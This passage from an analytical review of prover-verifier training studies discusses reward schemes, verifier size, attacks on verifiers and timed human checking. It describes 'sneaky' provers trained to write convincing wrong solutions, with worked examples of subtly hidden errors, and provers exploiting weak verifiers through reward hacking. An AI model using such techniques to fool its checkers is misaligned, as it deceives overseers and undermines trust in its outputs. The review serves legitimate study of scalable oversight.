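| 4 (wrong) | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the helpful role, SRC gives a positive reward only to solution 1, which is correct and convinced the verifier. Solution 2 is wrong and fairly convincing, and its reward of −1 is its relative score with the sign reversed. Solutions 3 and 4 get a flat −1. In the sneaky role, solution 1 gets the worst reward instead of the best because it is both correct and convincing, and only solution 2 gets a positive reward.

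PPO's update depends on how each reward compares with the expected reward, which is roughly the batch average. For SRC in the helpful role, the average is −0.25, so solution 1 becomes more likely, and the correct but unconvincing solution 3 becomes less likely by the same amount as the two wrong solutions. For CGC, the average is −0.75, and solution 3's reward is only slightly below it, while those of the wrong solutions are well below. With the score alone, the average is 0, and the wrong solution 2 becomes more likely.

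CGC depends on the verifier's scores staying near zero. If the verifier scored every solution to some problem 10 points lower, correct solutions in the helpful role would earn between −8 and −11, and the prover would get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer, which earns −2. The λ term in the verifier's loss makes this unlikely. SRC doesn't have this weakness because subtracting the batch average removes any such shift.

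### Where SRC departs from the theorem

Theorem 1 requires every role-aligned solution to earn more than every misaligned one. CGC meets this condition as long as its penalty is lower than every score. SRC meets it only among solutions that score above their batch's average, where aligned solutions earn positive rewards and misaligned ones earn negative rewards. In the helpful batch above, the correct solution 3 and the wrong solution 2 both earn −1, which violates the condition.

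It can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the sneaky prover writes three correct solutions that score 1 each and one clumsy wrong solution that scores −1, for an average of 0.5. The correct solutions are above average and misaligned, so each earns −0.5. The wrong solution is below average and earns −1, the lowest reward, even though it is the only one that fits the sneaky prover's role. CGC would give the wrong solution the highest reward, with −1 for it and −2 for each correct one.

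SRC also departs from the theorem's other condition, that the more convincing of two role-aligned solutions earns more. In the helpful role, two correct solutions that score below the average both earn −1, even if one is much more convincing. For example, four correct solutions that score 4, 3, 2 and 1 earn 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. However good the prover gets at a problem, some of its solutions will always earn −1, because the average changes with the batch and some solutions always score at or below it.

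Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately so that convincingness would take priority over role-alignment, and they report that the flat −1 helps training converge in practice. The example with the clumsy solution suggests why. Under CGC, a sneaky prover can improve its reward immediately by being wrong in any way, and work on being convincing later. Under SRC, a wrong solution earns a positive reward only if it also beats the average of its batch, so the sneaky prover has to stay close to solutions that look right.

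Wrong solutions written in an obvious style would also be poor training data for the verifier. After round 0, most of the correct solutions in its data come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role. If the two roles write in visibly different ways, the verifier can separate correct from incorrect solutions by style and never learn to check a step. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened with CGC, which trained less well than SRC. Their evidence is consistent with that explanation, but they say they may not have found the best settings for CGC.

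### When a round stops

In the main run, Kirchner and colleagues ended a round's prover training with SRC when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. With CGC, they also waited until fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's solutions were correct. With the score alone, there are no roles to compare, so they stopped once the prover's accuracy averaged below 20% over the last 80 training steps, by which point it had clearly learned to exploit the verifier. They made the next verifier's data from solutions sampled at checkpoints throughout the prover's training.

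Some experiments ran for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead. Kirchner and colleagues report no qualitative difference between the two kinds of stopping, but using both makes the schemes a little harder to compare.

In the main run, a round ends when the verifier can no longer, on average, rank the helpful prover's correct solutions above the sneaky prover's wrong ones. That makes sense for collecting exploits to train the next verifier, but it would be a poor place to end the whole procedure. OpenAI says that training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The strength of this evidence that the verifier is robust depends on how long the sneaky prover trains in the final round, because a verifier that is not fooled within 8,000 steps might still fail after 20,000.

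A reimplementation would also need several settings that are missing from the study. Kirchner and colleagues say only that they used the defaults from ChatGPT's post-training for the optimiser, learning rate and KL coefficient, and they give no value for λ. Kim and Lee, who trained much smaller open models, report using λ = 0.005 with a cross-entropy loss, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and four solutions per batch. These values are a reasonable place to start, but there is no particular reason to expect them to suit models of a different size.

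## Experiments against model verifiers

In the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, and it became harder for the sneaky prover to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues saw similar behaviour with verifiers up to about 16 times larger than the one in the main run. The method failed with a much smaller verifier and with one as large as the prover. The other two rewards gave weaker results.

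### Within a round and between rounds

During a round, both roles steadily raise their average score from the frozen verifier. The helpful prover mostly gets more problems right as the round goes on, then loses some of that gain near the end. The sneaky prover's accuracy eventually falls below 10%. In the first few rounds, its wrong solutions end up scoring at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

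Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful prover's late drop comes from sharing a network with the sneaky prover, since updates that make the sneaky prover better at giving wrong solutions can also affect the helpful one. Kim and Lee saw the same drop when they reproduced the game with smaller open models, Llama 2 7B as the prover and Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier. They kept most of the original design, so their result confirms the drop but does not test the explanation.

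With each round, the sneaky prover needs more training steps before its accuracy falls below 10%. The SRC reward probably explains why accuracy falls slowly. It gives the sneaky prover a flat −1 for a wrong solution that doesn't convince the verifier, but a smaller penalty for a correct solution that scores slightly above average. A sneaky prover that can't yet write convincing wrong solutions may therefore do better by continuing to write correct ones.

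According to OpenAI, an exploit from one round no longer convinces the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to look for a new strategy every round. In round 4 of Kim and Lee's reproduction, the sneaky prover did not find one that worked in the time it had. It failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the training problems, even though its prompt contained the correct answer, and Kim and Lee stopped the training there.

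### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, which they measured by pretraining compute:

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (a ten-thousandth) | Unstable training, weak provers, degenerate text |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸ (a thousandth to about a sixty-third) | Much the same behaviour as in the main run |
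| 10⁰ (equal) | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that gets no more robust over the rounds |

The run with the smallest verifier produced strange text. One solution from round 0 is for the earlier problem about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father, whose age is 45. It opens by repeatedly promising to introduce useful concepts and notations. Then it turns the ages into sums of money, claims that 3 × 5 = 190, and concludes that "he" paid 385 dollars. If a verifier that small can't check solutions at all, as Kirchner and colleagues suspect, training the prover on its scores can't lead to solutions a reader could use.

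The failure at equal size needs a different explanation, because a verifier as capable as the prover should be good at checking. Kirchner and colleagues think the problem is that the two models are too similar. This makes it easier for the sneaky prover to simulate the verifier's mistakes, so it keeps finding errors that the verifier overlooks, no matter how many earlier errors the verifier has trained on.

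The theory suggests another reason for the poor legibility, since a verifier that can solve the problem itself would accept a bare correct answer.

These explanations are guesses, and Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings might have caused both failures. They tuned the verifier's data mixture only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The study also describes no SRC runs with verifiers between a sixty-third of the prover's size and equal size, so it doesn't show where a larger verifier stops helping.

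### Attacks by provers trained only to deceive

The rising number of steps does not by itself show that the verifier improved, because the two prover roles share a network and the helpful prover's training might be slowing the sneaky prover down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers for only the sneaky role and tested them against frozen verifiers from five rounds of training.

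The researchers ran three kinds of attack, one for each reward. The SRC attack removes the shared network but changes nothing else in the set-up. The CGC attack tests whether robustness carries over to a reward not used to train the verifier. In the third attack, the prover maximises the verifier's score without regard to correctness. The researchers counted an SRC or CGC attack as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. They counted the third attack as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

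The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to beat. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. The round 0 verifier had trained only on the initial prover's ordinary mistakes, so one round of deliberately deceptive examples was enough for the next verifier to withstand 8,000 steps of attack. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute took much longer to become that robust. The SRC attacker and the attacker that maximised the score alone kept finding exploits until round 4.

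So the improvement doesn't depend on the shared network, and it isn't specific to the reward used in training. The second finding is more useful because people trying to fool a deployed verifier won't be limited to SRC.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

Another test, called best-of-n, evaluates the helpful prover and the verifier together. The prover writes n solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. The raw success rate would make later rounds look better even if the verifier learned nothing, because it rises as the prover improves. For example, if the prover gets 80% of its solutions right, picking one at random succeeds 80% of the time.

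Kirchner and colleagues removed this effect by making half of the n solutions correct and half incorrect, so that choosing at random always succeeds half the time. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from each round's helpful prover, and for each n they used only problems with at least n/2 solutions of each kind.

The test is much harder to pass when n is large. Suppose a verifier ranks nearly everything correctly but gives a very high score to one particular trick, which appears in 1% of wrong solutions. With n = 2, one solution is wrong, and the trick makes the verifier choose it about 1% of the time. With n = 200, 100 solutions are wrong, and the chance that at least one contains the trick is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cobbe and colleagues ran into this problem when their verifier chose from more than 400 solutions.

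Balanced accuracy was higher in later rounds, so each later verifier was better at picking out the correct solutions of its own helpful prover. Because both models change between rounds, the gain might come from a better verifier, a prover whose mistakes are easier to see, or both. Checkability needs the two to work together, so for that purpose it doesn't matter much which one improved.

The wrong solutions in this test come from the helpful prover, so they are failed attempts at a right answer, although training has made them convincing. A verifier could do well on the test and still be fooled by an error that someone put in on purpose.

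### Errors that still get through

As the verifiers improve, the wrong solutions that fool them have to change. Kirchner and colleagues print several that scored highly at different stages. An early one from round 1, for a problem about a man who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, contains almost no calculation and instead has speculation about the seller's motives and relatives. A round 0 solution about a student's three exams looks more like mathematics but contains three arithmetic errors: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33.

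A solution from late in round 3 is much harder to fault. It answers a problem in which Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The task is to find how much each pays.

| Step | Correct solution | Sneaky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Total area | 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 | 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 |
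| Gallons needed | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 2.875, so 3 | 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25, so 4 |
| Cost of the paint | 3 × $50 = $150 | 4 × $50 = $200 |
| Each person's share | $75 | $100 |

The only false step in the sneaky solution is the division, and everything after it follows correctly from the wrong number. The solution even explains, correctly, that the buyers must round up because they can't buy part of a gallon. This explanation makes the step look careful and hides the error. Only a false quotient above 3, or one of 2 or less, could change the result. If the solution had claimed 2.9 gallons, for example, rounding up would have given the right answer, 3. A reader can catch the error by noticing that 3 gallons cover 1,200 square feet.

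The two wrong answers to the Shawna problem fit the same trend. According to OpenAI, the sneaky prover's round 1 solution ended at 36 and contained a false multiplication, while its round 3 solution ended at 75 and got both multiplications right.

Some late examples are weaker. In a problem from late in round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from the start of November to the end of February and gets 75 logs from each tree. He needs 600 logs, or 8 trees. The sneaky solution gives November 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get nearly 17. The verifier still gave it a high score.

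To measure the trend beyond selected examples, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. The solutions became mostly sound but still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could find, so a stronger model may catch errors that the small verifier misses. In a pilot study, time-limited human checkers also judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds.

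Kim and Lee show a similar progression in their own variant, where a translator plays the two roles. The translator is a model that rewrites another model's finished solution. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. In round 0, the sneaky translator wrote a muddled solution ending at 210, then claimed that the verifier would be convinced. By round 8, it calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and gave that as the answer. Every line of that solution is true except the answer, which leaves out yesterday's books. The model that solves the problems had made the same mistake before its training, without any instruction to deceive.

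### A verifier that learns the writer's style

The sneaky prover improved in this way under SRC. CGC gives a role-aligned solution its raw score and any other solution a fixed penalty. Under CGC, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to increase only from round 5.

Within each round, the CGC sneaky prover's solutions quickly became wrong but took longer to become convincing. This would let the two roles drift into the different styles that Kirchner and colleagues suspect. If the helpful prover is right 80% of the time, the sneaky prover is right 10% of the time, and both write the same number of solutions, then 89% of the correct solutions come from the helpful prover and 82% of the wrong ones come from the sneaky prover. If each role also has a recognisable style, a verifier can classify about 85% of a balanced sample correctly just by identifying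 which prover wrote each solution. Learning to check arithmetic is harder, and it would improve on that figure only on solutions where the helpful prover is wrong or the sneaky prover is right.

A verifier that relies on the helpful prover's style is easy to fool, since a wrong solution in that style will pass. SRC rewards a wrong solution only if it is also convincing, so training strongly favors a sneaky prover that copies the style. Once it does, style no longer predicts correctness in the next round's data, and the next verifier has to use something else.

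To measure how easily helpful solutions could be distinguished from sneaky ones, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to classify them. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of the prover's training, each on only a small set of examples, so it could learn little beyond surface features. They scored it by ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen helpful solution above a randomly chosen sneaky one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

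In the first round of SRC training, the AUC came close to 1 by the end. In the last round, it stayed near 0.5. Under CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The study compares only two rewards, and CGC might have produced distinct styles but trained badly for another reason. The AUC in the last SRC round may also be low simply because the sneaky prover took a long time to start giving wrong answers in that round. Until it did, both roles were writing correct solutions to the same problems, so there was little difference to detect. Kirchner and colleagues add that CGC might have needed more rounds. Because its training went worse, they didn't show its solutions to human checkers.

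### Rewarding convincingness alone

In iterative Goodharting, the prover is rewarded only for the verifier's score, and its accuracy peaks and then collapses as it learns to exploit the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's compute from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. For most verifier sizes, the collapse took longer to arrive in later rounds. The prover's accuracy peaked higher with larger verifiers. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones also needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Medium-sized verifiers, with three thousandths to a hundredth of the prover's compute, improved the most. Smaller ones and the equal-sized one improved less, and the verifier with a thousandth of the compute sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

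This robustness didn't transfer reliably. When the researchers used SRC or CGC to train sneaky provers against Goodharting-trained verifiers, the attacks needed more steps in some rounds but not in others. Balanced best-of-n accuracy did improve in a test where the verifier had 0.3% of the prover's compute. In the pilot study, human checkers were no more accurate on solutions from later rounds.

Other researchers have seen the collapse within a round. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on mathematics problems against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second player that criticised the solutions kept the judge reliable throughout training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained against a model verifier discovered that empty symbols and gibberish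 could get a good score.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why a frozen verifier can't correct its own errors. If it accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones, its record of problems, solutions and verdicts looks the same as it would if all the accepted solutions were correct, so no analysis of the record can reveal the errors. In the paper's experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

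Moya and colleagues check some accepted answers against the truth and use the results to steer training away from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers, correctness on the test prompts reached 95.2%. Iterative Goodharting has a similar safeguard, because the grading program labels the prover's solutions between rounds, before the next verifier trains on them. In all three reward schemes, the verifier's improvement depends on ground-truth answers, and more rounds without them would not improve it.

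### What failed attacks say about soundness

Soundness is a claim about every problem and every prover of the given class, so one successful attack disproves it, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete and use them to rank verifiers by how much training an attacker needs. This amount rises over the rounds, with broadly consistent results across attacks, which is useful evidence that fooling a later verifier by this kind of training takes more computation.

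The attacks also searched a limited space. Every attacker learned only from the verifier's scores, and none used its weights, which would allow a more direct search for weaknesses. The KL penalty discouraged the attackers from straying far from the initial prover's writing. This suits one purpose of the test, which is to see whether the verifier detects small errors in otherwise normal solutions, but it makes the test a poor way to find out how the verifier scores gibberish.

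The definition of a successful attack also misses some verifier failures. An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful only if the attacker's wrong solutions scored as well on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that completely fooled the verifier on one problem in ten but scored badly on the rest would count as a failure, even though the verifier would be unsound by the definition of soundness.

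A guarantee needs a different kind of argument from an experiment. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with a probability of at least 1 in 200. This probability is small, but it holds against any prover because the prover can't know which requirement the organiser will pick.

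Zhang and colleagues also ran stress tests in which one model defended wrong answers and another rejected most of them. But they say a model can serve as the checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a fixed limit whatever strategy the prover uses. Nobody has established such a limit for the verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained.

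## The timed test with human checkers

The training reward includes no human judgement, so Kirchner and colleagues ran two separate tests of whether people could check the solutions more easily. The main study covered the helpful prover and the correctness-only prover. Their results on people checking sneaky solutions come only from a smaller pilot, which they call potentially flawed.

### How the main study worked

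Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors solutions to problems from GSM8K's test set. Some solutions came from the initial prover, some from the correctness-only prover after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the rest from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the main run. The contractors read one problem and solution at a time and had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false.

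Checkers could not use scratch paper, calculators, chatbots or the internet. They had to judge the whole solution and be lenient about awkward language, but they didn't need to solve the problem themselves. If they ran out of time, they had to guess from what they had read so far. According to the instructions, 45 seconds might not be enough to read everything, and this was by design.

In the study's sample task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each. A yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and a red bird weighs 20 pounds less. The question is how much a 20-pound container weighs with one of each animal inside. The solution gets 30 pounds for the bird and 60 for the snake, then correctly adds everything up to 260. But it also includes the phrase "the pink frog is a green toad", does the last addition as a long chain of partial sums, and gives the final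 answer in a unit called "ill". The checker has 45 seconds to decide that these are only faults of language and that the chain of sums is correct.

Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions to people at random, while ensuring that each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover. They paid for completed tasks and never told checkers whether a verdict was right. They limited each person to four hours of work to reduce the effects of practice and tiredness. The study collected 15,983 judgements, an average of 213 or 225 per person, depending on whether the total includes four people who were later excluded.

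They excluded those four because their results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The study doesn't name the statistical test, but someone who guesses 213 times will usually score between about 43% and 57%, so the four probably scored no higher than about 57%. Removing people because of their results can inflate an average, though not by much here. If the other 71 people averaged 80%, adding back four people at 50% would lower the average to about 78%. It would also lower the averages for all the provers, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

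### Checking the correctness-only prover

Checkers could reliably tell the initial prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. With the correctness-only prover, they became noticeably slower and less accurate.

It is hard to say how much less accurate the checkers were, because Kirchner and colleagues plot their accuracy and times without printing the values. The human-accuracy axis of the main chart is marked from 65% to 85%, which gives a rough idea of the range. OpenAI gives the only figure in words, saying in its summary that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on "less optimized solutions", which most likely means the initial prover's. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reported that the comparison was with solutions from the new training method. OpenAI didn't write that, although it may be roughly true of the last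 round, when people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the initial prover's.

A moderate fall in accuracy can double the error rate. For example, if checkers' accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, their error rate would rise from 15% to 30%. The fall looks larger after accounting for guessing. If a checker either knows whether a solution is correct or tosses a coin, 85% accuracy means knowing in 70% of cases, and 70% accuracy means knowing in only 40%. These numbers are illustrations that fit the chart's range, not results from the study.

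A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the judgements were spread evenly over ten sets of solutions, each set would have about 1,600, and random variation would move its average by only a percentage point or two. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same people and problems recur throughout.

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the solutions into four groups by how often the prover solved the problem, and found that accuracy fell most on problems it couldn't solve reliably. Legibility matters most on these problems, because a reader loses little by trusting a prover that is right 99 times out of 100, but needs to be able to check one that is right only half the time.

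Even so, unclear writing may not explain all of the extra errors. A checker who rejects a right answer because of its bad derivation, as with the swapped relations in Shawna's problem, follows the instructions but counts as mistaken. This should happen more often with the correctness-only prover than with the initial prover, since more of its right answers come with bad derivations. These rejections would still mislead someone deciding whether to use the answer, so it is reasonable to count them as errors. But the count then combines checkers who couldn't follow a solution with checkers who understood it well enough to see that the derivation was bad.

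The slowdown is probably understated. Kirchner and colleagues timed only the solutions that people labelled correctly, which leaves out the ones that confused them most. Checkers also had a 45-second limit, so a solution that would have taken two minutes to check counts as at most 45 seconds in the average.

### Level with the initial prover, not above it

Over the rounds of the main run, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the initial prover's, and it solved substantially more problems than the initial prover, though fewer than the correctness-only prover.

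Every round restarts from the initial prover, so the improvement across rounds is not a steady climb from that starting point. People did better on the final round's helpful prover than on those from early rounds, but only as well as on the initial prover. Reinforcement learning therefore made solutions harder for people to check when the verifier came from an early round, but not when it came from a late one. The study's title describes the result as an improvement, which is true compared with the correctness-only prover or an early round, but not compared with the initial prover.

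There may have been little room to improve on the initial prover, since it had learned from human-written derivations and the problems are easy. Matching it is also a little harder than it sounds, because half of the solutions that people saw were wrong. The initial prover's wrong solutions contain ordinary mistakes, while the helpful prover was trained to be convincing, so its wrong solutions ought to look better. If people caught them just as often, then presumably either the correct solutions had become easier to recognise or the mistakes were still easy to see. The published averages don't show which.

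The comparison between rounds is the study's cleanest evidence that the verifier used in training affects how well people can check solutions. The first-round and last-round provers differed only in the verifier they faced and in training time, which was longer for the last round. The extra training would more likely have hurt the later provers than helped them, because the correctness-only prover's solutions got worse with more training.

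OpenAI's summary includes correct solutions from three stages of training to the problem about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father. The initial prover writes two sentences and gets Shawna's age by squaring 3, an odd step that gives the right number. The round 1 prover writes seven sentences, some of which both state a relation and calculate with it. The round 5 prover writes nine short sentences, and usually states a relation in one and uses it in the next. A reader can easily check each of these sentences against the problem. OpenAI chose the examples, so they may be unusually tidy.

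Part of the contrast with the initial prover is due to the prompts. The initial prover saw two worked examples before each problem, while the helpful prover was asked to explain every step in detail. The difference in prompts can't explain the gains between rounds, but it makes it harder to compare the helpful prover's style with the style it started from.

### The pilot study

The pilot came first, and the main study corrected most of its faults.

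| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10 | 75, with 4 excluded afterwards |
| Time per solution | 1 minute | 45 seconds |
| Order | Round 0 first, then round 1 and so on, over a month | Solutions assigned at random, at most 4 hours per person |
| Solutions judged | Sneaky prover, iterative Goodharting, training with an equal-size verifier | Initial prover, correctness-only prover, helpful prover |

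The order of the rounds is the serious problem, because a change in the checkers over the month can't be distinguished from a change in the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Learning would make solutions from later rounds look more legible than they are, and fatigue would make them look less legible.

This matters most for the sneaky prover. People labelled a comparatively high share of its solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round. If the checkers improved with practice, the true fall was steeper than the measured one, but if they got tired, fatigue might explain some or all of it. The fall is plausible for other reasons, because the late sneaky solutions contain fewer and subtler errors, as GPT-4's ratings also indicated. Kirchner and colleagues also cite Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who made adversarial images that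 fooled both computer vision models and people under time pressure. But the paper's abstract presents the fall on sneaky solutions alongside the gain on helpful ones as if the same kind of evidence supported both, and the warning about the pilot appears only later in the paper.

The main study included no sneaky solutions, so it measured how well people catch the helpful prover's mistakes. Legibility also requires that people not be fooled by similar-looking incorrect solutions. Only the pilot tested people on solutions written to fool them, and they tended to be fooled more often as training progressed.

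It isn't surprising that people and the verifier moved in opposite directions, since each new verifier was trained on the tricks that had worked before and the human checkers were not. If the pilot worked like the main study, nobody told the checkers when they had been fooled, either. Someone who had just seen twenty solutions in which a relation from one sentence turned up in another might well start looking for that trick, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this. They do suggest using the sneaky prover to supply subtly flawed solutions for training models that point out errors to people.

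The pilot's two other results are even weaker. For iterative Goodharting, where the verifier's score is the prover's whole reward, people judged solutions from three rounds and showed no significant difference in accuracy between them. This result provides almost no information, because there were only ten checkers and the order of the solutions could have hidden a gain or a loss. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence of better legibility. The other result is the human evidence for the claim that provers trained with a verifier of their own size were accurate but hard to check. That claim doesn't depend on the pilot alone, because it also rests on the text of the solutions, which Kirchner and colleagues call degenerate.

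### Short of time, not short of knowledge

With no time limit, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and compare answers, so the solution's clarity would hardly matter and every prover would score near the top. The 45-second limit is meant to prevent this by making capable people weak checkers, in the hope that they will behave like people checking solutions beyond their ability.

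A checker who is short of time wants a short solution that makes the decisive step easy to find, while one who lacks knowledge may want a much longer solution that defines its terms and justifies steps an expert would skip. A method that helps the first kind of checker could therefore fail the second. The second kind is the one that matters if the aim is to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, but the study included no such checkers.

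The time limit also makes long solutions look bad regardless of quality. With the correctness-only prover, a checker could run out of time while reading a second method for solving the problem and have to guess. Given ten minutes, she might have done as well as with the initial prover, or better, since two methods that agree are good evidence for an answer. The study therefore shows that these solutions are hard to check quickly, but not how hard they are to check with more time. A reader with plenty of time presumably couldn't check the later samples either, since they are largely unintelligible.

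Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In OpenAI's example, the round 5 solution is several times longer than the initial prover's, yet people judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the initial prover's. If only length mattered under the time limit, the longer style should have made people less accurate. But one example doesn't show how long the solutions were overall, and the study doesn't report how length relates to human accuracy.

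When a problem is easy, checkers can also ignore the solution. Someone good at arithmetic can solve the frog problem in her head, by adding three fifties, a 60, a 30 and a 20, and then look only at the final answer. Checkers were told they didn't need to do this, but they could. Those who did would have been equally accurate on clear and muddled solutions, which would shrink the measured gap between provers. The remaining gap comes from checkers who read the solutions. It is unknown how large the gap would be on problems that nobody can solve in 45 seconds.

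### Which solutions the checkers saw

For each prover and problem, Kirchner and colleagues looked for one correct and one incorrect solution among 128 samples. In each round, about a third of the problems had only correct or only incorrect samples, so the researchers dropped those problems.

This rule is less drastic than it sounds, because it mostly removes problems that the prover almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If a prover gets a problem right 95% of the time, the chance that all 128 samples are correct and the problem is dropped is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%. At 99% the chance is about 28%, and at 99.9% it is 88%. The rule probably also removes many problems whose official answer is wrong, because a good prover will disagree with such an answer nearly every time.

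The rule leaves a harder set of problems for a more accurate prover, because it removes the problems that a prover always solves and a more accurate prover has more of those. This strengthens the result for the helpful prover, since people became more accurate over the rounds while the problems they saw probably became harder. It weakens the result for the correctness-only prover, which was the most accurate of all. Its remaining problems were probably the hardest, so some of the checkers' extra errors may be due to the problems and not to the writing. Those errors were concentrated on problems that the model solved unreliably, which fits either explanation. Comparing the provers only on problems they all shared would help to separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

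The test needs a balance of correct and incorrect solutions to separate legibility from persuasiveness, but this balance also makes the results harder to apply to deployment, where most solutions may be correct. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and a deployed prover is right 90% of the time. Of every 1,000 solutions, she accepts 720 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 97% of what she accepts is right. But she also rejects 180 correct solutions along with 80 wrong ones, so she is right 80% of the time overall. Accepting everything would have made her right 90% of the time. Whether her checking was worth the effort depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

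Kirchner and colleagues report a combined average for correct and wrong solutions, which doesn't show which kind of error became rarer. A checker could average 80% by accepting 95% of correct solutions and rejecting 65% of wrong ones, or by accepting 65% and rejecting 95%. She would let through 35 of every 100 wrong solutions in the first case and only 5 in the second. The gain over the rounds might therefore come mostly from people accepting more correct solutions, which would be useful but wouldn't help much with catching mistakes.

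People may also read less carefully when errors are rare, for example after accepting forty good solutions in a row. In this study half of the solutions were wrong, which gave checkers good reason to stay suspicious.

### The people and what they had at stake

All 75 checkers came from one pool of contractors, and the study doesn't describe their mathematical background. The comparison between provers is still fair, because random assignment gave every prover the same kind of reader, but the results may not generalise to other readers. Teachers who mark such work every day might be less easily misled by muddled solutions, and people who dislike mathematics might do badly on all the solutions.

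Paying contractors for completion encourages them to rush, since one who guesses after ten seconds earns as much as one who uses the full 45, and neither learns how well they did. Four of the 75 people scored at chance level, which suggests that random clicking was uncommon, but people may still have made little effort in general. Less effort would probably widen the gap between provers, because a reader who isn't trying hard still benefits from a clear solution but not from a tangled one.

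The verdicts had no consequences, so the checkers lost nothing by being wrong. They also had no "unsure" button and could not ask the prover about a step. A person deciding whether to act on an answer could, for example, set a doubtful solution aside or ask a colleague about it. Zhang and colleagues, who study people reviewing a fixed model's answers, allow for a reviewer misjudging even a check prescribed in advance. They also let the reviewer question the model, which may fail to answer a fair question properly. The timed test has neither complication, which makes it easier to interpret but less like ordinary use.

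### Whether anyone has repeated it

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the test with people. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited Kirchner and colleagues for the finding that this training helps people check solutions in limited time. Kim and Lee repeated the training on smaller open models, but used a model instead of human readers. Later tests with undergraduate raters used models that had not been trained this way.

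Researchers now often ask a strong model to rate legibility. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making models' reasoning more efficient, averages estimates from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro of the percentage of a solution that is illegible or irrelevant. Its prompt instructs these models to ignore whether the final answer is correct. Emmons and colleagues give their model rater an example about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete and correct derivation in German scores 0 out of 4 for legibility because the question was in English, while the single line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4. A German reader could check the German derivation in a few seconds. Ratings like these measure readability, so they can't confirm or overturn the result with human checkers.

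Another group could replicate the test without OpenAI's models by training open ones, as Kim and Lee did, and giving the solutions to new checkers. The most useful addition would be to include sneaky solutions in random order, since the only evidence on sneaky solutions still comes from ten people who saw the rounds in sequence.

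## The cost in accuracy and attempts to remove it

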